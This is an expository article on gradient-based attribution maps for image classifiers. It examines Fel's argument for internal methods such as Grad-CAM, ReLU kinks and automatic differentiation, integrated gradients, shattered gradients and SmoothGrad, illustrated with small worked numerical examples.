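# Gradient-based attribution and its reliance on a differentiable model

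## Attribution maps and the case for internal methods

Gradient-based attribution techniques explain individual predictions of a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on examples. For one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's rating of the photograph as a greyhound, these techniques score each part of the input based on how steeply the output changes with that part. This steepness is a derivative, so the techniques need a model with useful derivatives. Researchers have applied them to image classifiers since at least 2013. They require little extra work because the software that trains a network already computes derivatives.

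The resulting numbers form an attribution map. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines this map as the contributions of a network's N inputs to one chosen output, arranged in the shape of the input. For an image, the map is a heatmap.

In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar gives an example of why people argue about these maps. VGG-16, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, rated "greyhound" the most likely class, at 35%, for a picture of a dog guarding a copy of Molnar's book. A map made from the gradient highlighted the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book. A map from Grad-CAM, which uses the values of a layer deep inside the network, highlighted only the book. Nobody can check either map against a correct one, because the pixels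 the network relied on are not known in advance.

Because there are no known correct explanations to check attribution maps against, the case for one kind of method has to rest partly on how the methods work. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on large vision models, briefly argues that Grad-CAM and related methods explain a network more faithfully because they use its structure.

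### From pixels to a score

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a typical network as one long nested formula:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ

Here x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b is a set of added constants (biases), and φ is a function whose graph is not a straight line. Without φ, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum. In image networks, φ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

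In a convolution, the most common layer in image networks, a small set of weights (a filter) slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. The sums from one filter, usually after ReLU, form a grid called a feature map. A pooling layer then shrinks the grid by replacing each small window of values with their maximum or average. Convolution and average pooling are linear operations, as Wang and colleagues note, but taking a maximum is nonlinear.

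In a three-pixel example, the brightnesses are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The convolution gives −0.1 and 0.7. ReLU turns these into 0 and 0.7, average pooling gives 0.35, and a last layer with a weight of 4 gives 1.4.

Some networks also contain gates. A gate is a factor that the network computes and multiplies by another signal to control how much of that signal passes. In LSTMs and GRUs, two designs for processing sequences, gates typically take values between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.1 lets a tenth of the signal through.

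The final number, 1.4 in the example, is the score, the single output that an attribution map explains. An image classifier produces one score per class, then converts the scores together into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score before this conversion, since a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. They gave this reason for a related technique that generates an image typical of a class. With two classes scoring 2 and 1, the standard conversion gives the leading class a probability of about 73%. If the other score drops to 0, that probability rises to about 88%, although the leading class still scores 2.

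The gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to each input. Software computes it with a backward pass, which runs through the network in reverse and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's derivative. In the three-pixel network, the last layer contributes a factor of 4, and average pooling splits this into 2 for each of its two inputs. ReLU blocks the 2 where its input was −0.1 and passes the 2 where its input was 0.7. The convolution passes the remaining 2 to the third pixel with a plus sign and to the second pixel with a minus sign, so the gradient is (0, −2, 2). Brightening the third pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, as the gradient predicts.

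### Saliency and gradient × input

Simonyan and colleagues began from a model simple enough to need no explaining, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to any one image a straight-line approximation does, and the gradient supplies the weights. Their attribution map, the saliency, is the size of the gradient:

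saliencyᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the score and xᵢ the i-th input. For a colour image they kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. A high saliency marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, in either direction. (Fel describes the method in the same way, though the formula in the thesis leaves out the absolute value.)

They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. The network had learnt only from image labels, not boxes, and the boxes derived from its saliency maps gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the contest's winner. This is decent evidence that saliency tends to fall on or near the object, but weaker evidence about what the network used, because a classifier can rely on the grass around a cow to recognise it.

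Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps considerably:

(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The product of the gradient and the input can be read as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Part of the improvement may be cosmetic, because the product contains the image itself. Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph.

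The two formulas can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a fully transparent model. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. To show what happens to signs, we can add a debt x₃ of $3,000 that doubles over the same period. The total is then C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ − 2x₃, or $109,000.

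| Input | Amount | Gradient | Saliency | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| x₂ | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| x₃ | 3,000 | −2 | 2 | −6,000 |

The last column reproduces the three terms of the sum, so it adds up to the total. (Ancona and colleagues mistakenly print the second product as 1,000; their own total requires 10,000.) If the formula also had a constant term, the products would add up to the score minus that constant, which is the score at the actual input minus the score at an input of zeros. Saliency ranks x₂ first and x₁ last, and it doesn't show that the debt counts against the total.

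Both columns are correct. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, while one asking where the existing capital came from needs the products. Ancona and colleagues call the first local attribution and the second global attribution, and they hold that explanations should usually be global.

They also proved that on a linear model, gradient × input gives the same answer as four other methods, including occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the drop in the score. Any disagreement between the methods must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of a network, such as ReLU, maximum pooling and gates. The agreement can extend to real networks. On a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the five methods gave nearly indistinguishable results.

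### Three families of methods

Fel sorts attribution methods for vision models into three families. Gradient-based methods propagate the derivative of the score all the way back to the pixels. They include saliency, gradient × input, and variants that average the gradient over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or along a path from a reference image to the real one (integrated gradients).

Internal methods build the map from the activations of a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ give each feature map in that layer a weight for the target class and add up the weighted maps. The sum is a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for the ResNet50 network, which the methods then stretch to the size of the image. This takes one forward pass and a short backward pass.

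Black-box methods change the input, run the model again and measure how the score changes, without using gradients or activations. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, while RISE hides many random patches at once. These methods work on any model but can require many runs, about 8,000 for one RISE map according to Fel.

Other authors classify these methods differently. Both Molnar and Wang et al. put Grad-CAM under gradient-based methods, which is reasonable because it gets its weights by averaging gradients. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel et al., 2023) calls it a "gray-box" method because it uses gradients from only the last layers. Comparing saliency with Grad-CAM therefore means comparing two ways of using gradients. Saliency takes the derivative back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and combines the derivative with that layer's activations.

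### The argument and its premises

Fel's case for internal methods takes up two sentences, which serve as a bridge from the account of gradient-based methods to the account of Grad-CAM. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Gradient-based methods assume that the model is differentiable.
2. They may not fully exploit the model's architecture.
3. Internal methods do make use of that architecture.
4. Therefore internal methods give more faithful explanations, that is, explanations in closer agreement with what the model does.

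Fel does not say which "architectural components" the gradient neglects. Pooling and gating are natural candidates, since both affect how much of a signal reaches the next layer, but Fel names neither in this passage. The thesis's introduction does mention pooling, but as part of a general description of convolutional networks. Anyone who cites Fel for the claim that gradients mishandle pooling or gating is therefore adding their own example.

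The assumption of differentiability matters less to the argument than its place at the start suggests. Fel defines it as requiring the model to have a continuous derivative everywhere, but immediately adds that this is "not strictly true for ReLU networks", whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Grad-CAM also needs a derivative, and Fel ends the discussion of internal methods by restricting them to "differentiable convolutional models". Neither gradient-based nor internal methods would work on a model with no derivative at all. Grad-CAM could have an advantage only if the problem is in the earlier layers, which its backward pass does not reach.

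"Exploiting the architecture" can mean using more of the network's layers or using information about how the network is built. Saliency uses more layers, because its backward pass goes through all of them, whereas Grad-CAM takes derivatives only through the last few. But the gradient that saliency computes depends only on the network's function. Two networks that are built differently but give the same output for every input have the same gradient wherever it exists, while their hidden layers, and hence their Grad-CAM maps, may differ. In this sense Fel is right that the gradient contains no separate information about how the network was built. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since Wang and colleagues list the same property, which they call implementation invariance, among the axioms that a good attribution method should satisfy.

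Fel's argument also needs the unstated premise that a method which uses more of the architecture will describe the model's behaviour more accurately. The thesis does give a concrete advantage of Grad-CAM, which is that its coarse grid yields a smooth map without the speckle typical of raw gradients. But this is an advantage in appearance, and Fel warns later in the same chapter that a coherent-looking map may have little to do with the model's actual reasons. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) add that gradient-based CAM methods, including Grad-CAM, are limited because gradients measure local sensitivity, which may differ from causal contribution. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) goes further and treats maps from both gradients and activations as tools for quick inspection, and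 changes to the input as the real test of what a model relies on.

Fel restricts internal methods to differentiable convolutional models, which is stricter than necessary. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) computed Grad-CAM on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors. They arranged the final block's vectors in a grid and treated it as a set of feature maps. It is unclear whether the maps can be trusted on these models, since the ranking of methods changed with the architecture. Eshghi and colleagues also describe Score-CAM, which uses no derivatives. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and takes the resulting score as that map's weight. For a model whose gradient is unusable, Score-CAM fits Fel's argument better than Grad-CAM does.

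Some of the open questions are mathematical. It is still unclear whether the abrupt changes of slope in a ReLU network spoil the gradient at the images people want explained or only at rare points between them, and how much a slope measured at a single image can miss even when it exists. Pooling layers, gates and hard choices between parts of a network each need checking separately, because a backward pass may carry their effect correctly, distort it or lose it. The empirical questions are what CAM and Grad-CAM obtain from a hidden layer that a full backward pass does not, and whether their maps agree better with the model's measured behaviour.

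## When a neural network has a gradient

ReLU networks don't meet Fel's condition that the derivative be continuous everywhere, but a saliency map requires much less. Distinguishing four properties helps show how much less.

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as we like, so its graph has no jumps.

It is differentiable at a point x if a straight-line approximation works there. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, use the standard definition, which requires a vector g such that

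[f(x + h) − f(x) − g·h] / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

Here h is a change to the input, ‖h‖ is its size, and g·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The error of the approximation must shrink faster than the change. The vector g is the gradient.

A function is continuously differentiable, or of class C¹, if it has a gradient everywhere and the gradient itself never jumps.

A function is differentiable almost everywhere if the points without a gradient form a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no length on a line, no area in a plane and no volume in space. A point drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being in such a set.

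The function x² has all four properties. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, with a kink at zero, so it is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere but not C¹. The same is true of maximum pooling, because max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), which has its kink where a and b are equal. Networks of convolutions, ReLU and pooling also have a bounded slope near any given input. Every function with that property is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem, which *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) takes as a starting point.

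So Fel is right that these networks are not C¹. But a saliency map for one image only needs a gradient at that image.

### One linear formula per region

The three-pixel network from the previous section shows what the gradient looks like between the kinks. Its score is

S = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₃ − x₂)

Each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, which gives four cases:

| Condition | Score | Gradient |
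|---|---|---|
| x₂ < x₁ and x₃ > x₂ | 2x₃ − 2x₂ | (0, −2, 2) |
| x₂ > x₁ and x₃ > x₂ | 2x₃ − 2x₁ | (−2, 0, 2) |
| x₂ > x₁ and x₃ < x₂ | 2x₂ − 2x₁ | (−2, 2, 0) |
| x₂ < x₁ and x₃ < x₂ | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The image (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) falls in the top row. If we brighten the second pixel past 0.3, the image moves into the next row. The score changes continuously, passing through 1.2 at the border, but the gradient jumps from (0, −2, 2) to (−2, 0, 2).

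Larger networks of this type work the same way. Once we fix which ReLUs pass their input and which value wins in each maximum-pooling window, every remaining step is linear, and the steps collapse into one formula:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

W(x) is a table of weights with one row per class, and b(x) holds one constant per class. Both change only at the borders between regions. The gradient of a class's score is that class's row of W(x), so gradient × input adds up to the score minus that class's constant in the region. This matches the investment example, except that the weights now apply only within the region.

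A border lies where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero, or where two values tie for the maximum. Inside a region, each of these conditions is a linear equation in the pixels. Unless the equation holds for every image in the region, its solutions form a flat sheet with no volume.

Photographs do not come from a smooth distribution, however. Neighbouring pixels in an overexposed sky can have identical values, and a filter that subtracts one from the other then outputs exactly zero, where the ReLU has its kink. The image (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) puts the three-pixel network at this kink. Real networks usually add a learned constant before the ReLU, which moves the kink away from uniform patches, but the claim that inputs land on a kink with probability zero is still about idealised inputs.

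### What software returns at a kink

The backward pass is a form of automatic differentiation, which differentiates a program step by step. When a step has no derivative at the current value, the software substitutes a fixed number. For example, the libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero.

Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, showed how this can go wrong with the function

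f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For positive x the second term vanishes and leaves x. For negative x the first term vanishes, and the second again gives x. The function is therefore just x, with slope 1 everywhere, including at zero. The chain rule, however, gives ReLU′(x) + ReLU′(−x), which at zero is twice whatever number the software substitutes. Call that number s. The table shows the slope at zero that the software would return for four ways of writing x, all with a true slope of 1:

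| Program | s = 0 | s = ½ | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10x − 9[ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)] | 10 | 1 | −8 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | ¾ | 2 |

Setting s to ½ fixes the middle two programs but not the last one, which needs s² + s = 1, or s ≈ 0.618. Kakade and Lee point out that no value works for every program. They propose an algorithm that approaches the kink from a random direction and uses the slope found there. Under certain conditions on how the library implements its functions, the algorithm returns a valid slope using at most six times the computation needed to evaluate the function.

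Bolte and Pauwels (2020) explain in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* that automatic differentiation acts on programs, not functions. It differentiates the code as if every decision, such as which side of zero a value falls on, were fixed. If we write ReLU(x) as ReLU(−x) + x, the function stays the same, but TensorFlow's slope at zero changes from 0 to 1. The attribution map at a kink can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the network, which is a small exception to implementation invariance.

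Bolte and Pauwels proved that, for continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces, the software's output equals the true gradient inside each piece. They also proved that adding up this output along a straight line from one input to another gives exactly the change in the function, whatever the software substitutes at the kinks. Integrated gradients averages gradients along such a line, so its scores account for the whole change no matter how many kinks the line crosses.

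The usual argument that rare kinks do no harm has a gap. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) constructed two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on a set that fills half of the interval. This problem does not arise in neural networks because their pieces, and the borders between them, come from well-behaved formulas such as polynomials and exponentials. For such functions, Lee and colleagues proved that automatic differentiation gives the true derivative at almost all inputs, provided the numbers substituted for derivatives at kinks meet a mild condition.

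They also found a case where the libraries break that condition. TensorFlow and PyTorch give the square root an infinite slope at zero. The program √(x·0) always outputs 0, so its slope is 0, but the software multiplies infinity by zero and returns "not a number" as the slope for every x. A badly chosen substitute can make the gradient invalid everywhere, not just at isolated points.

### Rounding

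These theorems concern real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them, and any finite set has measure zero. A result that holds "almost everywhere" could therefore fail at every number the computer can represent. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) give a program for which this happens.

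They then showed that in ordinary networks where every neuron has its own bias, the software returns the true derivative wherever one exists. At a kink, it returns a slope that the network has at points arbitrarily close by, as long as s is 0 or 1. The share of parameter settings that lie on a kink is at most the number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of values the computer can store. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion values, the limit is about 0.02%. With 16-bit numbers, which allow only 65,536 values, the limit exceeds 100% and so doesn't restrict the share at all.

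This result does not fully apply to image classifiers. It concerns derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, with the input held fixed. It does not cover maximum pooling, and only a weaker version applies to networks with convolutions, because a convolution uses the same bias at many positions. The proofs also assume that the software makes no rounding errors.

Rounding can make the choice of s affect training. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. Both copies had the same starting weights and received the same batches of images in the same order, but one used s = 0 and the other s = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, their weights stayed identical until step 65, then abruptly separated. At that step, the input to a ReLU in the first hidden layer was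 exactly zero. When Bertoin and colleagues repeated the run in 64-bit arithmetic, the separation disappeared.

To measure how common such events are, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small fully connected network with 256 neurons per hidden layer and ran the whole MNIST dataset through the network with each set. They counted a set of weights as affected if s = 0 and s = 1 gave different gradients on at least one batch.

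| Precision | Affected sets of weights | Affected batches | Median relative difference in affected batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows the size of the difference divided by the size of the gradient for s = 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, a typical affected gradient changed by 25 times its size for s = 0.

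The column for batches can't be right, at least for 32 bits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so it has at most 60,000 batches. For 40% of the sets of weights to have an affected batch, at least 0.0007% of all batches must be affected, and with batches of 256 images the minimum is about 0.17%. The percentages for sets of weights are safer to cite.

The share of affected weights grew with the width and depth of the network and with the number of images. Bertoin and colleagues also found affected weights in two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, at lower precision. They found none in VGG11 in 64-bit arithmetic, but they tried only 40 sets of weights.

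The choice of s also affected training, and the standard choice, s = 0, worked best overall. VGG11 lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, once s was more than about 0.1 away from zero, and ResNet18 became almost impossible to train beyond 0.2. Neither network used batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. With batch normalisation, the choice of s made no visible difference to VGG11's accuracy.

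### From weights to pixels

Fel cites Bertoin and colleagues for the remark that ReLU networks are not C¹. But their experiments only used gradients of the training loss with respect to the weights. They did not measure a derivative with respect to a pixel or make an attribution map, so their results are only indirect evidence about saliency.

Some of this should carry over to pixel gradients, because the backward pass to the pixels goes through the same ReLUs. If no ReLU has an input of exactly zero, s has no effect on the weight gradients or the pixel gradients. The rates need converting, though, because Bertoin and colleagues counted a set of weights as affected if even one batch in the whole collection was, while an attribution map concerns one image. If images are affected independently, 40% of weight sets over 60,000 images corresponds to roughly one affected image in 100,000.

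That estimate is for a small network with random weights. A large vision model computes millions of ReLU outputs per image, so exact zeros should be more common, although each one affects a smaller part of the signal. None of these papers reports how often an exact zero visibly changes a saliency map.

Anyone who is worried about a particular map can test it by computing it with s = 0 and again with s = 1. If the two maps agree, the choice of s did not affect the result. Bertoin and colleagues describe a way to do this without changing the library, which is to replace each ReLU(x) with

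ReLU(x) + s·[ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x]

The bracket always equals zero, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the software computes the bracket's slope at zero as 1, so it returns s as the slope of the whole expression there.

In the three-pixel network, the test would expose the kink at (0.2, 0.2, 0.9). With s = 0 the gradient is (0, −2, 2), and with s = 1 it is (−2, 0, 2), which moves the saliency from the second pixel to the first. Each is the correct gradient on one side of the kink, so a tiny change in this image's brightness would change the explanation in any software.

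### Kinks, jumps and inputs that come in steps

"Not differentiable" can refer to three problems, and kinks are the mildest. At a kink, the score is continuous and has a usable slope on every side.

A jump is worse, even though a function with a jump can still be differentiable almost everywhere. Suppose that a model gives a score of 5 if the third pixel is brighter than 0.5 and a score of 0 otherwise. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. The 2020 theorem by Lee and colleagues covers programs with such if-then branches, so the software's answer of zero is correct. But it is useless as an explanation, because at a brightness of 0.9 the saliency of every pixel is zero, although the whole score depends on the third one. Adding up gradients along a line from a black image also gives 0, although the score rises from 0 to 5. The result by Bolte and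 Pauwels about adding up gradients doesn't apply, because it requires a continuous function. Rounding, decision trees and hard choices between parts of a network all create such jumps and need different remedies.

The third problem is that a model's inputs may be discrete even when the model itself is smooth. A sentence either contains a word or does not, so there is no small change for the gradient to describe. Potyka and colleagues blame discrete data for the poor reputation of gradients in work on text and images, counting images as discrete because pixels have whole-number values. For smooth models with continuous inputs, they prove that the gradient is the only attribution that is "locally quantitatively faithful". But their definition of that phrase is nearly the definition of a derivative, so the result mostly restates that a function has only one gradient at a point.

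Their diagnosis is convincing for words but less so for pixels. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255 of the range. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel can rise by 25 such steps before the gradient changes. A deep network may have kinks so much closer together that a single step crosses several, but storing the image in finer steps would not remove them.

### How much the C¹ condition matters

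For an ordinary ReLU classifier with continuous scores, Fel's caveat about C¹ is correct but matters little in practice. The gradient exists at almost every input, the software computes it correctly there up to rounding, and a second backward pass can show whether a particular map depends on s. The caveat would matter much more for a model whose score has jumps, but such a model fails continuity, a more basic condition than C¹.

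Kinks don't give internal methods much of an advantage either, because the problem they cause is probably rare. Grad-CAM's short backward pass does cross fewer kinks, and it crosses none in a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer.

Grad-CAM++ needs more smoothness than saliency does. The formula Fel gives for its weights contains second and third derivatives of the score. Inside a region of a piecewise linear network, both are zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It can work only if the score first passes through a curved function such as an exponential.

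For saliency, the distance to the nearest kink matters more than the small chance of landing on one. At (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), the gradient gives the second pixel a slope of −2, which holds until that pixel brightens by 0.1 and is zero after that.

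## What the slope at one input leaves out

A gradient can exist, and software can compute it correctly, and it can still mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, away from the kink at x = 1, the slope is 0, so saliency and gradient × input both assign x an attribution of zero. But x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

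This problem is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so a little more or less of it changes nothing. A slope of 0 correctly describes what a small change would do at x = 2, which is local attribution in the sense of the investment example, but it poorly explains where the output of 1 came from. Sundararajan and colleagues formally require that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this requirement, which they call sensitivity.

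### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The formula multiplies the distance input i moves from its baseline by its average slope along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1.

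That equals the whole rise in the output because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. In practice, the software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path, so the method needs that many backward passes and the sum is only approximate.

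Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole increase, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. Another method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which credits each input with ½. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

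The result also depends on the baseline. If we start the saturated example from 1.5 instead of 0, x gets an attribution of zero again, since the output was already 1 there. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero attribution because it equals its baseline value, even if it is part of a blackbird that the classifier is identifying.

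### When the path meets a kink

The path from 0 to 2 crosses a kink at x = 1, but by the theorem of Bolte and Pauwels, the average slope along the path still accounts for the whole change in output. A single point has no length, so the slope at the kink doesn't affect the average, and because the output is continuous, none of the change happens there.

Integrated gradients can fail when the path runs along a kink instead of across it. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but a straight line has no volume in the space of images, so the whole path can lie where the function is not differentiable. When Lundstrom and colleagues extended the theory to networks with ReLU and maximum functions, they required that the path meet the kinks only in a set of zero length. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients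 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which violates this requirement. The two values tie at every point on the path, so integrated gradients is undefined.

Ties like this can occur with real images. A path from a black baseline only scales the brightness, so two pixels that are equal in the photograph stay equal along the whole path. For the three-pixel network and the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), the attributions are (0, −0.4, 1.8) if the software uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero, and (−0.4, 0, 1.8) if it uses 1. Both add up to the score of 1.4, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

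Close to such a kink, integrated gradients is defined but unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues demonstrate this with the difference between two inputs, ignoring its sign: F = max(y₂ − y₁, y₁ − y₂). With a baseline of (0, 0), two nearly identical inputs give these results:

| Input | Output | Attribution of y₁ | Attribution of y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

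The attribution of y₁ differs by 2 however close together the inputs are, so averaging along a path does not guarantee a stable map. (The paper prints the two values with their signs swapped, which doesn't affect the argument.) Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such a jump cannot happen if the gradient changes at a limited rate. An attribution then changes by at most (M + wL/2) times the change in the input, where M is the steepest slope for that input, w is the width of its range, and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes.

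Integrated gradients are the same kind of quantity in ReLU networks as in smooth ones, despite the kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced every ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that can approximate ReLU as closely as we like. As the approximation improves, the attributions for the smooth network converge to those for the ReLU network, as long as the path doesn't run along a kink.

### Shattered gradients

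A ReLU network has one gradient per linear region. If the regions are small and their gradients unrelated, the gradient at a photograph gives little information about the gradients at nearly identical images. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues investigated how a network's depth affects how quickly its gradient changes from one input to nearby ones.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) first examines networks that take one number and output another, with random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. It computes the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which one value doesn't help predict the next.

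They then proved that, in a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so it is about 0.001 after 10 layers and 0.00000006 after 24. Two inputs are typical here if each activates half the neurons in a layer and a quarter of the neurons respond to both. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output through a skip connection. With batch normalisation, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the depth. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how strongly the network scales down each block's contribution.

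Convolutional networks showed the same pattern on photographs from CIFAR-10. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the pixel gradients of the images in a batch, for networks of 2 to 50 layers. The gradients became more like noise as depth increased, and this happened much faster in networks without skip connections.

These findings date from 2017, and the proofs concern networks with random starting weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering, and many later image classifiers have the skip connections that limit it. Applying the halving law to a trained classifier therefore requires new measurements. The findings are often cited to explain why saliency maps look noisy, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes shattering as a known property of deep networks.

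Trained networks provide some direct evidence. As an illustration, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel as a photograph was moved in a straight line towards a copy with so little added noise that people could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Ancona and colleagues tested attributions more broadly by setting random groups of pixels to zero and comparing the change in the score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, the gradient-based methods they tried, including integrated gradients, were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

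It is still unclear whether the noise comes from the model or the method. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that pixels scattered seemingly at random might be central to the network's decision. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls this uncertain. Training clearly affects the noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that networks trained on images altered to fool them often have sharper and sparser gradients. Some of the speckle in an ordinary network's map may therefore accurately reflect a network that reacts erratically to small changes in its input.

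### SmoothGrad and the blurred model

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the noise away. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the maps by eye to be more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, so this judgement concerns only appearance.

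Smilkov and colleagues describe the method as smoothing the gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as effectively replacing the model with a smoothed one, and for a continuous, piecewise linear model the two descriptions are equivalent. Define the blurred model as the average score over all possible noise:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Its gradient is

∇f_σ(x) = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)]

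SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from n samples. The second equals sign swaps the order of averaging and differentiating, which is valid because the model's slope is bounded and a noisy copy of the input lands exactly on a kink with probability zero.

In the three-pixel network, the gradient at (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) is (0, −2, 2). With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's noise switches on the first ReLU in about 24% of the copies, and the average gradient becomes (−0.48, −1.52, 2). The blurred model responds to small changes in the first pixel, while the real model doesn't respond until that pixel has darkened by 0.1. The −0.48 comes from a nearby kink, which may be worth knowing about, but the real model's slope for that pixel at this input is 0.

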